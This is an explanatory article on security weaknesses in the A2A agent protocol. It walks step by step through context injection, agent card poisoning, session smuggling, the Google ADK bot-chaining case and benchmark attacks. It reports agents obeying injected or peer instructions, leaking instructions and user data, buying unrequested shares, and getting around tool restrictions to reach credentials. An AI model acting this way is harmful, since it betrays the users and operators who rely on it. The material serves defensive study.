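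A separate test gives a better idea of what the method might miss. Lotfi and colleagues ran the first two stages on 14 protocols whose state machines other researchers had already worked out. With a language model judging whether differently worded labels meant the same thing, A2ABREAK recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. If it missed a similar share of A2A's transitions, the search would also have missed any attack that depends on those transitions. It also produced hundreds of transitions that weren't in the reference versions, but these are less of a worry because the later checks go back to the specification's text.

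The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification alone and asked it to find attacks under the same assumptions. In two attempts, it produced nine candidates, and the verification step rejected all of them, mainly because existing rules already prohibited the attacks. Lotfi's team concludes that a language model needs an explicit state machine to keep track of what the protocol allows. The comparison slightly favors A2ABREAK because it had five runs to Claude's two and its designers decided what counted as a success. The difference is still large, with eleven confirmed findings for A2ABREAK and none for Claude.

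For three of the findings, the team also built formal models, which a program can search systematically for counterexamples. They used Alloy, a language for describing relationships, to model who owns a context and who vouches for a skill, and TLA+, which suits systems that change step by step, to model chains of delegation. Each model included A2A's existing protections. In all three, the program found a permitted case that broke the security goal, and adding the proposed protection removed the problem. These results are stronger than an argument in prose, but they still depend on whether the researchers read the specification correctly.

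### The eleven findings

Lotfi and colleagues explain three findings at length: unattested skill claims, context injection and identity loss. For the other eight, they give only a name, a type of threat and the relevant parts of the specification, so readers have to infer some of how each attack works.

| Stage | Finding | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | Confirmation that an agent has the skills on its card |
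| Discovery | Signing-key trust gap | A settled way to decide which signing keys to trust |
| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | A check that a client may join an existing conversation |
| Task execution | Leakage after revocation | A rule that ends an open stream of updates when the client loses access |
| Task execution | Artifact chunk integrity gap | A way to confirm that an output sent in pieces arrived whole and unaltered |
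| Task execution | Concurrent access | Protection against a task changing between the server's check and its action |
| Task execution | Unverified webhook address | Proof that a client controls the address it registers |
| Interruption | Authorization scope amplification | A limit on how much access a paused agent may request |
| Interruption | Multi-hop identity loss | A record of who made the original request, for agents further down the chain |
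| Interruption | Circular delegation deadlock | A way to notice that agents are waiting for one another in a circle |
| Interruption | No timeout from interrupted states | A limit on how long a paused task can wait |

Some of these gaps are more serious than others. A task that waits forever wastes resources but exposes no information, and a server's developers can prevent it with a timer. The webhook finding must also be narrower than it sounds, because the specification already recommends that servers reject private addresses, and fully compliant servers do so. The remaining attack presumably involves public addresses, such as sending a server's notifications to someone who never asked for them.

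Existing rules also cover part of the authorization finding. In its September guide to A2A, the Agentic AI Foundation points out that pausing a task doesn't authorize anything by itself, and that an agent can't assume a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages. Those rules restrict what an agent does with permission it already has, but not how much permission it asks for.

A server's developers could close several of the gaps on their own, for example by having the server cut off a stream when a client loses access or lock a task while it handles a request. Closing other gaps requires a shared format. A client can't check the pieces of an artifact unless the server sends something to check them against, and agents can't detect a circle of delegations unless each one passes on a record of the chain so far. Lotfi and colleagues make the same argument about identity loss, saying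 that the protocol has to define the protection because every participant has to enforce it.

Context injection is a hard case for the claim that the protocol is at fault, because a careful server can prevent it on its own.

### A stranger in another customer's conversation

Suppose an honest travel company and a criminal both have accounts with the booking company. The criminal has obtained the identifier of one of the travel company's contexts, perhaps from a leaked log file. The attack then takes five steps:

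1. The criminal's agent logs in with its own valid credentials.
2. It sends a message with the travel company's context identifier and no task identifier. A2A allows this, because a returning customer starts a new task in an old conversation in the same way.
3. The booking company's server checks the credentials and the form of the message. If the message named a task, the server would also have to check that the task belonged to that context. This message names no task, so there is nothing to conflict.
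4. The server creates a new task for the criminal inside the travel company's context.
5. The booking agent gives its model the earlier conversation, and the model uses it to answer the criminal.

The server never compares the sender with the client that started the conversation. In the last step, the booking agent is following the A2A Protocol specification, which advises agents to use a shared context to make their answers relevant. The answer might disclose a traveller's dates, earlier approvals or the travel company's business terms. Checks on who may read a task don't help, because this task belongs to the criminal.

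The attack also works in the other direction. The criminal's message stays in the conversation, and the criminal can add more later. The model reads these messages the next time the travel company makes a request. If one of them misstates what the traveller has approved, the booking agent may act on it.

By contrast, if the criminal asked for a list of the tasks in that context, they would see none of the travel company's tasks, because A2A has a binding rule about listing. The specification therefore protects each task's record more firmly than the conversation that connects the tasks.

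The attacker needs to know the context identifier, and nobody will guess a long random one, so the attack usually requires a leak. But some identifiers are less random. Eon's engineers write in their Agentic AI Foundation post that they put the asking user's identity into the context identifier so that the remote agent knows who is asking. Someone who knew the format and a user's name would already have part of such an identifier. This shows that developers use context identifiers for purposes other than secrecy, though not that Eon's system is open to the attack. The Agentic AI Foundation guide warns that knowing a task's identifier shouldn't be enough to access the task, and the same reasoning applies to contexts.

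To close the gap, Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record which authenticated client created each context. When a message arrives with a context identifier, the server checks the sender against this record before it loads any history. If the sender is neither the owner nor someone the owner has authorized, the server returns an authorization error and leaves the conversation unchanged. In the example, the server would reject the criminal's message between the third and fourth steps.

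Under A2A, the booking company's server can identify which travel company is calling, but not which traveller. Binding contexts to their creators would therefore keep the criminal out of the travel company's conversations, but it wouldn't separate two travellers who use the same travel company, because both look like the same client. The travel company would have to keep them apart itself or, like Eon, find its own way to pass on the user's identity.

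### Who should check ownership

The developers of A2A's official Python SDK had discussed this problem months before the study appeared. On March 25, 2026, amit-raut proposed a change to the SDK on GitHub, titled *SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, and rated context injection 8.6 out of 10 for severity.

The change would have let developers supply a function that identifies the caller. The SDK would then have remembered the first caller to use each context and rejected anyone else. If developers didn't supply the function, the SDK would have logged a warning and let the request through. This default would have kept existing servers working, but left them exposed until somebody noticed the warning and acted on it.

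A reviewer for the project, mikeas1, objected that A2A doesn't require a context to belong to a single user and that authorization for contexts is "entirely up to the agent developer". The reviewer said the SDK couldn't impose one policy on everyone but could make it easier to plug one in. In April, a second reviewer added that the SDK never uses the context identifier to store or fetch data. It passes the identifier and information about the authenticated user to the developer's own code, so the developer already has what the authorization check requires.

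These are good arguments. A family planning a trip or colleagues at different companies may want to share one conversation. The specification gives the example of several team members following the same task. It also makes sense to put the check next to the data it protects, and the developer decides where the conversation history is stored and who can read it.

However, the rule that Lotfi and colleagues propose could still allow all this, because it permits any sharing that the owner authorizes. A2A already takes this approach to tasks. The server must limit access, but the agent's developers decide who gets it. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a gap. Under the study's method, vague delegation to developers doesn't count as a deliberate design choice, but the reviewers regard this delegation as intentional.

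It's also unclear whether the rule is missing. Lotfi and colleagues read the mandatory authorization checks in the specification's security section as covering only operations on tasks. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops identity tools for agents, describes the same section as requiring a check on every operation. Sending a message is an operation, so a server that admits the criminal might already be violating the specification. But a developer could satisfy that requirement by checking only whether the criminal's account has permission to send messages, and it does. Unless the context has an owner, the server has nothing more specific to check. The specification at least needs clearer wording.

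The history of the Python SDK suggests that leaving the check to developers is risky. The second reviewer mentioned fixing "a few bad patterns" in the project's own sample code for connecting A2A to Google's Agent Development Kit. Developers copy samples, so a mistake in one can end up in many products.

The proposed fix had problems too. Google's automated reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found that the code as first written would never log its warning when the hook was missing, and amit-raut corrected this. The reviewer also flagged that the SDK would keep its list of owners only in memory, so after a restart the next caller to use a context would become its owner, even if that caller was the attacker. Like the address checks that developers wrote to stop request forgery, this check is simple to describe but can fail in several ways.

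The proposal was still open on May 6, but the maintainers did take up its other half, which concerned agent cards that direct a client to an internal address. ishymko's *Prepare URL validation infrastructure for agent card and webhook SSRF protection* outlines shared address checks for cards and webhooks. Developers could allow local addresses where needed, and the SDK would connect only to the address it had checked, which prevents DNS rebinding. The plan doesn't cover context ownership.

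Changes to the Java SDK show how much the specification's wording can matter. A fix by jmesnil (2026), merged on March 12, makes the SDK reject a message whose context doesn't match its task, as the specification requires. The specification also requires authorization for access to tasks. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026), published in late June, reports that version 1.1.0 of the Java SDK added a way to plug in this authorization for each user. The announcement came more than three months after A2A 1.0 was final. A binding rule doesn't produce working code immediately, but it gives maintainers a reason to write it, and they can no longer argue that the matter is up to each developer.

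Lotfi and colleagues reported context injection and identity loss to the A2A project, along with their proposed fixes. They write that its Technical Steering Committee has responded and that they are working with it to change the specification, but they don't describe the committee's position. A careful developer can already add the check for context injection, so a new rule would mainly protect customers of developers who would otherwise forget it. But to fix identity loss, even a careful developer has to wait for the other companies in the chain to act.

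### Evidence from other protocols

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares A2A and MCP with two less common protocols, Agora and Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Agora lets agents negotiate their own message formats and record them in shared documents. ANP gives agents identities that don't depend on a central authority. The researchers identify twelve risks and rate them by likelihood and impact across three phases: creating a system, operating it and updating it.

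The ratings are qualitative judgments based on documentation and earlier research. They can help a developer decide what to examine first, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed. The comparison also doesn't identify a proven design that A2A could copy. ANP builds identity into its lowest layer, but Anbiaee and colleagues found no rigorous security tests of either ANP or Agora, and note that Agora's design assumes that agents cooperate.

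Their one experiment concerns MCP. According to the researchers, MCP has no mandatory check that ties a tool to the identity of its provider. If an agent connects to two companies' MCP servers and both offer a currency converter under the same name, the agent may run the wrong company's tool. The researchers framed this as a falsifiable claim and measured how often the wrong tool ran under several realistic rules for choosing between servers. The experiment supports the wider argument about missing rules better than a risk rating does, although it covers only one omission and doesn't involve A2A.

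Older analyses of A2A may be out of date because the protocol has changed. In 2025, Habler and colleagues applied MAESTRO, a framework for listing threats to AI agents layer by layer, to the first versions of A2A, concentrating on agent cards, task integrity and authentication. According to the Agentic AI Foundation guide, a MAESTRO analysis by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, listed forged cards and weak server identity as the top threats in one layer. Version 0.3 of A2A then added a field for card signatures in July 2025, and version 1.0 specified how to create and check them. The threat list is now mainly of historical interest, but the change shows that A2A's designers can add a protection to the specification without redesigning the protocol.

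A2ABREAK relies on reading and formal models, and doesn't test its attacks on running agents. Lotfi and colleagues leave building a testbed where researchers could try each attack to future work. Context injection has some practical support, because amit-raut publicly reported confirming it against version 0.3.25 of the Python SDK about six months before the study. That finding therefore isn't entirely new, although the paper describes all eleven as new.

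## The view that agents trust what other agents tell them

A message can come from the right company, in the right format, through an SDK with no known flaws, and still lead the receiving agent to do something its user never asked for. Suppose the booking agent reports that it has found a flight but needs the traveller's calendar for the next six months to rule out a clash. The travel agent has already checked the booking agent's certificate, and the message follows the specification. Whether the travel agent sends the calendar now depends on how its language model handles that request.

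People who think the fault lies in the receiving agent argue that patches and protocol rules can't solve the problem. They say an agent "trusts" its peer when the program copies the peer's text into the model's input, next to the user's request and the developer's instructions, and the model produces its next action from all of it.

*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) puts this in a short formula:

y = F(q, C)

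Here F is the agent, q is the user's request, C is everything that reaches the agent from outside, such as tool descriptions, tool results and messages from other agents, and y is the agent's tool calls. An ideal agent would follow instructions only from q and use C for information. A real agent may follow instructions it finds in C, which is why the paper calls it "honest but vulnerable".

Language models have no dependable equivalent of the libraries that reduced SQL injection. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* describes a broad consensus among AI researchers that prompt injection has no reliable fix, though Kaspersky sells security products.

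Instructions in a document are easier to handle than requests from another agent, at least in principle. A hotel review has no legitimate reason to contain instructions for an agent, so a developer could aim for an agent that ignores them all. A remote agent often has a good reason to ask for something, such as a missing departure city. A travel-booking agent that ignored all such requests couldn't complete a booking, so its model has to judge which ones belong to the task. A request for the departure city does, and a request for six months of calendar entries probably doesn't, but no field in the message marks the difference.

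Within one company, developers often arrange agents in a hierarchy, in which an orchestrator divides work among sub-agents. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), sub-agents carry out the orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently. An attacker who controls one minor sub-agent can hide instructions to the orchestrator or other sub-agents in its ordinary output. In one experiment that the survey describes, a single doctored image passed from agent to agent and overcame the safety restrictions of more than a million of them. None of the attacks the survey compares required access to the channels between agents, so encrypting those channels would not have stopped them.

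### Whether models treat peers differently

All this would be true of any outside text. The stronger claim is that models obey other agents more readily than they obey people or documents. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested this claim in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) on 18 models current in July 2025.

Each model ran an agent that could use a computer's terminal, and the harmful instruction was to install a program that gives an attacker control of the machine. When the instruction came directly from a user, 17 of the 18 models carried it out. When it was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved during a harmless task, 15 did. When one agent retrieved the document and passed the instruction to a second agent, all 18 models carried it out, including those that had refused before.

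The comparison rests on very few models. Only one had resisted the user and only three had resisted the document, so at most four could have behaved differently toward a peer. The set-up also made obedience likely, because the second agent never dealt with the user and received all its information from the first, which in effect supervised it. Lupinacci and colleagues built the system with LangGraph, a library for coordinating agents, and one operator controlled everything in it. The situation is different when an AI travel agent deals with another company's booking agent, because no single operator controls both. The models tested are also now well over a year old.

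In the few models that changed their behavior, safety training led them to refuse a suspicious command in one setting but failed when the same command came from a peer. A developer who has tested an agent only against hostile users therefore can't assume that it will also withstand hostile agents.

### Agent card poisoning

A remote agent can influence a client before the two have exchanged any messages, because the client's model usually reads the remote agent's card when it decides where to send a task. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, from March 2026, follows an instruction from a card to a theft in a simulated hotel booking:

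1. The client agent collects the cards of remote agents and stores them, before any user has asked for anything. The description on one card contains an injected instruction.
2. A user asks for a hotel and supplies a name, travel dates and payment card details.
3. The client builds a prompt for its model out of the user's request, its own instructions, a list of available tools and the full text of every stored card.
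4. The model returns a plan. It begins by sending the whole booking request to an address the attacker chose, and then delegates the booking in the normal way.
5. The client carries out both steps, because both use tools that the model is allowed to use.

Keysight doesn't name the model or give a success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often. Keysight also has a commercial reason to present the attack as serious, because it sells CyPerf, a product for testing network defenses, and version 26.0.0 includes the attack as a test.

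The client in the simulation was unusually exposed because its model could send data to any web address and run Python code. If the client could have sent data only to the agents it delegated to, the model might have produced the same plan, but the first step would have failed.

The attacker also gains less than it seems to in this example, because a malicious hotel agent that wins a booking receives the guest's name and dates anyway. A poisoned card is more useful for taking details that the hotel agent would never have received, or for taking bookings meant for a competitor. Step 3 makes the second use possible, since a client that puts every card in its prompt exposes its model to text from agents it never hires. Keysight's scenario has only one hotel agent, so it didn't test whether a poisoned card can take a competitor's bookings.

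The danger is in the parts of the card that contain free text for a model to read. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts four such fields among the 14 in the version 1.0 format: the agent's name, description, skills and provider. The skills field has the most room for text, because each skill has its own description and sample requests.

Signing doesn't make this text safe. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that the company that signed the card may have put the instruction there itself. They also consider an attacker who breaks into an honest company's website and replaces its card. Clients with that company on their approved lists would then accept the attacker's text. A client could detect the switch by requiring a signature, unless the attacker had also obtained the signing key.

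For now, few agents advertise themselves on the open web. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards. Companies that get cards from a registry or directly from a partner face fewer strangers, although their clients' models still read whatever the cards contain. (A card can also exaggerate an agent's abilities to win work, which is a problem even if it contains no instructions.)

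### Agent session smuggling

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it named agent session smuggling, which unfolds over a whole conversation. A malicious remote agent accepts a task and eventually returns what the client asked for, but before that it uses the open conversation to send its own requests to the client.

A malicious remote agent sees every reply and can adjust its next message, whereas an attacker who plants an instruction in a document usually gets one attempt with each reader and has to write it without knowing how the model will respond. The agent might start with a harmless question, use the answer to write a more convincing one, and ask for something sensitive only after several normal exchanges. Both sides keep the conversation's history, so a late request looks like a continuation of earlier ones. Unit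 42 cites previous research showing that attacks spread over several turns are much harder to defend against. A language model can also run the attacker's side, so no person has to write the messages.

eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* describes two demonstrations that Unit 42 built using A2A and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents. In both, the client was a financial assistant with access to a user's investments, and the malicious remote agent was a research assistant that supplied market news.

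In one demonstration, the user looked up their portfolio and then asked for a briefing on news about the AI market. The financial assistant delegated the briefing to the research assistant, which responded with what looked like clarifying questions. In answering them, the financial assistant gradually revealed the user's earlier conversation, its own instructions, and a list of its tools with the format each one accepts. The financial assistant's activity log contains 17 entries between the original request and the final briefing, all from this unwanted exchange.

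In the other demonstration, the research assistant sent additional "requirements" while preparing a briefing, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. The attacker had to know about the purchasing tool beforehand, either from public information or from an attack like the first one.

The user would not have noticed either attack from the conversation. A typical chat service shows only the client agent's final answer, which in both cases was the briefing the user wanted. Unit 42's researchers could see the rest of the exchange because they used a developer interface that displays every internal step.

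Unit 42 reports no success rate for either demonstration and had not seen the attack in real use. In the same article, Palo Alto Networks recommends several of its own products against such attacks. The researchers also let the financial assistant buy shares without asking its user, which a brokerage might not allow. Still, the demonstrations show that the attack needs no flaw in A2A. Unit 42 makes this point itself and expects the same weakness under any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation and remember it.

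It argues that MCP is safer because MCP servers mostly handle isolated requests and don't use language models. That fairly described most servers in 2025, but an agent behind an MCP server can keep its own record of earlier requests, even if the protocol doesn't, and adapt its answers in the same way.

Unit 42 mainly recommends that a person approve sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model can't influence, such as a notification on the user's phone. It also suggests comparing each of the remote agent's requests with the user's original task and ending the session if the requests stray from that task. The first demonstration would probably be harder to catch this way, because asking which companies the user has invested in is much closer to summarizing the news than buying shares is. Signed cards would help a client avoid impostors, but Unit 42 acknowledges that they can't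 prevent someone from subverting an agent the client already trusts.

Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents. However, the best-documented case from a real project went wrong even though it had only one administrator.

### The Google ADK repository

Google develops the Python version of ADK in a public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and review changes. Anyone can open an issue to report a problem or a pull request to propose a change. By June 2026, Google had AI agents helping with both. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how an outsider could have used one of these agents to start another. Lisichkin works for Pillar Security, a company that specializes in securing AI systems.

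One of the agents sorted incoming pull requests. It ran when a member of the public opened one, and could read the request, label it and post a comment. Two other automated workflows, based on Google's Gemini models, could review code or carry out a written instruction. To start either one, a person had to have a trusted role in the project, such as collaborator, and mention the agent in a comment. Ordinary code read each comment and passed it to the right workflow.

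The weak point was the sorting agent's account. GitHub has special accounts for automated programs, but this agent posted as adk-bot, a normal user account with the collaborator role, so GitHub treated its comments as coming from a trusted person.

An attack would have gone as follows:

1. An outsider opens a pull request with an injected instruction in its description.
2. The sorting agent follows the instruction and posts a comment that mentions the restricted agent.
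3. The comment comes from a collaborator's account, so the restricted agent starts, with the outsider's text as its instructions.
4. The restricted agent acts on that text with its own tools and credentials.

The model ignored Lisichkin's early attempts but complied once the request for a comment looked like a routine part of sorting pull requests under the project's guidelines.

The restricted agent's credential didn't allow changes to the project's code, and Lisichkin at first thought it was fairly harmless. But it allowed its holder to edit other people's comments and to submit and dismiss reviews. The developers also hadn't limited which commands the agent could run, so an attacker could have used the agent to extract the credential, then used the credential to do things the agent's usual tools didn't offer.

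Lisichkin worked out how an attacker could use this to get malicious code into ADK. The attacker would open a pull request that mixed a genuine fix with harmful code, and wait for a collaborator to pass it to a reviewer. The attacker would then open a second pull request, containing the injected instruction, to falsify the record of the first. The collaborator's comment would seem to ask for an automated review, an approval from the review agent would appear below it, and the labels would match. A maintainer would still have to merge the code, but it would look as if others had already checked it.

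### The second path and Google's response

Over the weekend after the discovery, the ADK team added two more workflows. One analyzed new issues from the public. The other wrote code to fix an issue, but only when a trusted person requested it in a comment. The analyzing agent also posted as adk-bot, so an outsider could write an issue that led the agent to make that request.

This path was potentially more serious because the fixing agent had access to the bot's long-lived token, a key for Google's AI services and a key for a Google Cloud account. Its developers had tried to limit it to two programs, one for managing code and one for working with GitHub. Lisichkin found that the code-management program can start other programs, so the agent could bypass the restriction. The restriction also didn't cover the files that the agent wrote. Even without bypassing it, an attacker could have used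 the bot's account, because both permitted programs already had the bot's token.

Lisichkin says it isn't clear from public information whether a thief could have used the bot's token to change the main code directly. Google later confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, but in a project that it used only for managing GitHub.

Pillar reported the first path on June 2 and the second on June 5. By July 2, Google had removed the workflows involved in the second, although the bot's token still had broad access. On July 9, Google said it had strengthened the repository's defenses against the first path, but did not specify how. On July 21, it said it had fixed the second.

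Google gave public credit for the first report but paid no reward. Its panel explained that a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious change, and wrote, "We don't reward vulnerability reports that require social engineering". The forged approvals would have required social engineering, meaning deceiving people, because they had to fool a maintainer. This reason doesn't apply to the second path, where an attacker could have stolen the credentials without deceiving anyone. Google said it rated the impact of that path lower because code goes through a further internal review before it joins Google's own codebase. It had not yet decided on a reward when Lisichkin published the findings on August 3.

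Lisichkin tested the first path in a replica of the repository and combined the result with what was publicly visible in the real one. That evidence supports less than Pillar's claim that this is the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system.

| Part of the first path | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| An outsider's text controls what the sorting agent posts | Real repository, where another researcher had made it post a harmless marker |
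| The sorting agent's account has a collaborator's role | Real repository |
| The sorting agent's comment starts the restricted agent | Replica |
| The restricted agent reveals its tools | Replica |
| The review agent approves changes | Real repository, after a collaborator had asked for a review |
| The attacker falsifies the approval record | Replica |

For the second path, Pillar sent Google a video showing the attack from an issue to the theft of the bot's token, but Lisichkin doesn't say where Pillar recorded it. No one has reported a complete attack on the real repository, although Pillar gave Google a log of other people's injection attempts there. In *I'll just call you*, a poster for the DEF CON security conference, Lisichkin more cautiously describes "one of the first documented agent-to-agent paths" to this kind of compromise.

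### Persuasion or authorization

On one reading, the case is about persuasion, because everything else resulted from an agent following text that a stranger wrote. Lisichkin describes an agent that reads untrusted text and holds a credential as "a privilege escalation primitive that speaks English", meaning that an outsider can gain the agent's privileges by talking to it.

On another reading, the decisive mistake was in an authorization check. The code that started the restricted agent checked that the comment came from a collaborator's account, when it should have checked that a maintainer wanted the agent to run. The restricted agent then worked as its developers intended, following instructions from anyone who passed the check.

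The second reading explains the first path better. The sorting agent acted on text from a human stranger, and no model evaluated and accepted a claim from another agent. That makes the sorting agent a confused deputy. If adk-bot had lacked a collaborator's role, the restricted agent would not have started, and the attack would have produced only a strange comment on a pull request. Removing that role works every time. A model that resisted 99 out of 100 injected instructions would have been a weaker defense, because an outsider could keep opening pull requests until one succeeded.

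But correct authorization wouldn't have made the second path safe. The fixing agent read the whole issue and all its comments, which anyone could write. Even if a real maintainer had started the agent for a good reason, it would have read a stranger's instructions while holding the bot's token, so the attack could still have succeeded.

Session smuggling is similar. The research assistant was the agent the financial assistant had chosen, so confirming its identity would have changed nothing. To prevent the share purchase, a check would have had to establish whether the user had approved it.

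The two readings therefore call for different fixes, but neither requires a model that can't be fooled. Saboo and Dong (2026) give the same advice in Google's own guidance, *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, which was published two weeks after Lisichkin's findings but doesn't mention the case. They tell developers to assume that an attacker can trick the model and to enforce limits outside it. In their example, a customer asks a support agent for a $10,000 refund on a $149 order. An instruction to the model never to exceed the order total might fail, so ordinary code should enforce that limit.

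| Fix | Reading it follows from | Who recommended it |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent its own identity with narrow permissions | Authorization | Pillar and Google |
| Let one agent start a more privileged one only after a check that injected text can't satisfy | Authorization | Pillar |
| Minimize the tools and credentials of any agent that reads outsiders' text | Persuasion | Pillar |
| Run code that an agent writes in an isolated environment with no network access | Persuasion | Google |
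| Enforce business limits in ordinary code | Persuasion | Google |
| Require verified human review before merging a change | Both | Pillar |

In Google's own repository, the isolated environment it recommends, with no credentials or network access, would have made the tokens in the second path much harder to steal. Saboo and Dong also recommend that each agent sign every change it makes to a database, so that investigators can trace the change to the agent. Signing would have helped Google investigate an attack but not prevent one, because the sorting agent did post the comment and its signature would have been valid.

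Google has also adopted a check that addresses persuasion more directly. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud's platform for business agents now checks an agent's proposed tool calls against the user's intent and rules written in plain language before running them. Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai designed the approach. It fits the financial assistant well, because a request for news doesn't justify buying shares, but it is less suited to the sorting agent, whose job was to post comments. The only request in that case came from the outsider who had opened the pull request, so the check would have needed a rule about what the comments could contain.

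Unit 42 and Pillar both recommend human approval, but software has to record the approval and match it to the right action. ADK can make an agent wait for confirmation before it uses a tool. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) describes a flaw in this feature, rated 9.3 out of 10, that let an attacker forge the confirmation by inserting events into the session's history. ADK didn't check whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether it needed confirmation, or whether the confirmed details matched the original request. Version 2.5.0 fixes the flaw.

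## How far validation and filtering stop hostile messages

Ordinary code can inspect a message from another agent when it arrives, before the language model reads it, before a tool acts on it, and before a browser displays anything to the user. Operators use four kinds of check at these points.

Schema validation compares a message with the protocol's definition of its format. It catches a charge with no amount, or a name where a date should be. It would accept the inflated $900 charge from the earlier example, because $900 is a valid amount.

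Content sanitizing removes or disables active code, such as a script inside an itinerary that the traveller will open in a browser. Browsers follow published rules about what runs as code, so a sanitizer can apply the same rules. No such rules define what a language model will treat as an instruction, so a sanitizer cannot identify injected instructions with certainty.

Lifecycle limits cap how many tasks a client can leave paused, how long a task can wait, and how many times agents can pass it on. They also include loop detection, which looks for tasks that depend on one another in a circle. Because these limits work by counting and tracing tasks, the wording of a message does not affect them.

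A guardrail is a separate filter, often a language model, that inspects an agent's inputs or outputs and blocks text that looks malicious. It can catch attacks that nobody wrote a rule for, but it also misses some attacks and blocks some legitimate requests.

### Six attacks on A2A's own samples

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured how A2A systems respond to attacks that call for different checks. The test system came from the A2A project's official samples. In it, a user talks to a host agent, which delegates work over A2A to three remote agents. All four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025.

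The researchers adapted this system to travel, healthcare and finance by changing the agents' instructions, tools and cards. For most of the attacks, they had 100 test cases in each domain. The six attacks were:

- Agent card spoofing: the attacker publishes near copies of a genuine card, each with one small change, such as a look-alike letter in the name or a different web host. A model has to pick the genuine card from a set that also contains ten altered ones.
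- Capability cloaking: a remote agent has a harmless card but does things the card doesn't mention. In the test, one such agent joined an otherwise honest system and returned made-up answers.
- Half-open task flooding: a client sends many requests that each lack some detail. The remote agent pauses each task to ask for the detail, the client never replies, and the paused tasks keep occupying the server.
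- Cycle overflow: a client asks for work that never settles, such as choosing a hotel to suit the flight, then a flight to suit the hotel, and so on until both are ideal.
- Agent-side request forgery: this is SSRF delivered through A2A. The client supplies the address of a file inside the remote agent's own network, and the host passes it along.
- Artifact-triggered script injection: a remote agent returns a document containing code that the user's browser might run.

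Five of the attacks succeeded in every trial in all three domains. Card spoofing, which Li and colleagues tried on five models, succeeded in about 82% of trials on average. Capability cloaking also lowered the system's score on harmless tasks, from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare, and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

The researchers also tried the attacks on LangGraph and Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Only three apply to LangGraph, a library for coordinating agents, because it has no discovery step and doesn't expose paused tasks. Those three, cycle overflow, request forgery and script injection, succeeded in every trial. On ANP, card spoofing succeeded in 98% of trials and the other five attacks in all of them. The weaknesses are therefore not specific to the wording of the A2A specification, although the same team built all three test systems and added no special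 defenses.

### What a text filter caught

Li and colleagues repeated four of the attacks after adding NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used toolkit for filtering a language model's inputs and outputs.

| Attack | Success without a filter | Success with NeMo | Check better suited to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | About 82% | Not measured | Proof of who issued the card |
| Capability cloaking | 100% | Not measured | Comparing the agent's behavior with its card |
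| Half-open task flooding | 100% | 85–91% | Limit on paused tasks, timeout |
| Cycle overflow | 100% | 66–73% | Loop detection, limit on rounds |
| Request forgery | 100% | 23–48% | Address check |
| Script injection | 100% | 91–94% | Content sanitizing |

Schema validation doesn't appear in the last column because all six attacks can use well-formed messages.

The filter did best against request forgery, where a single message contains an internal network address that the filter can recognize. It still missed between a quarter and a half of the attempts. The five-step address check described earlier would be a better defense, because it examines where the address leads rather than the request's wording.

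Text filters have almost nothing to detect in half-open flooding because each message looks legitimate. A typical test message asks for a cheap hotel near an airport but omits the dates, as honest customers often do. The harm comes from the number of unanswered requests from the same client, which a filter that judges one message at a time can't count. To stop this attack, the server has to record who opened each task and count the ones still waiting. Cycle overflow was a little easier to catch, probably because the request sometimes describes the loop explicitly.

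Session smuggling defeats a text filter for much the same reason, since each of the research assistant's questions could have been a reasonable one.

The script injection result has a different explanation. NeMo sat between the user and the system's front end and didn't inspect traffic between the host and the remote agents. The user's request was harmless, and the dangerous text came from a remote agent. The result shows that a general text filter at the outer edge is a poor defense, but not how well a filter between agents would work. Sanitizing content is a more dependable defense against scripts than filtering text.

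Li and colleagues also recommend stricter instructions that tell the host agent to refuse internal addresses and remove scripts on behalf of its neighbors. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this is enough. Its six agents were told to reject unauthorized requests, but four still fell for at least one attack that took them outside their assigned role.

The same paper tested sanitizers at every boundary between agents, rather than only at the outer edge. They reduced the success rate of instructions injected in outside content from 43% to 9.5%. Even at the lower rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

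### What the benchmark counted as success

A score of 100% depends on the definition of success, and some of A2ASecBench's definitions are generous to the attacker.

The researchers counted a script injection as successful once the client agent received an artifact containing a harmless marker, even if no browser ran any code. They put their test code inside a Markdown code block, which a browser page normally displays as text. Many of the artifacts might therefore have done nothing, and the 100% figure measures only how often they were delivered. Request forgery had a stricter test, in which the remote agent had to fetch the forbidden address and return the marker it found there.

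The card spoofing experiment mainly shows that a model can't establish a card's origin by reading it. Some altered cards differed from the genuine one only in version number or in whether the agent offered streaming, and nothing in the text of the cards shows which one is real. A blind choice among one genuine card and ten copies would be wrong 91% of the time, and the models did only slightly better. In a separate run with three, five and seven copies, they failed in 76%, 87% and 95% of trials, against 75%, 83% and 88% for a blind choice. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues have since built SecCard, which checks cards before a client calls the agent.

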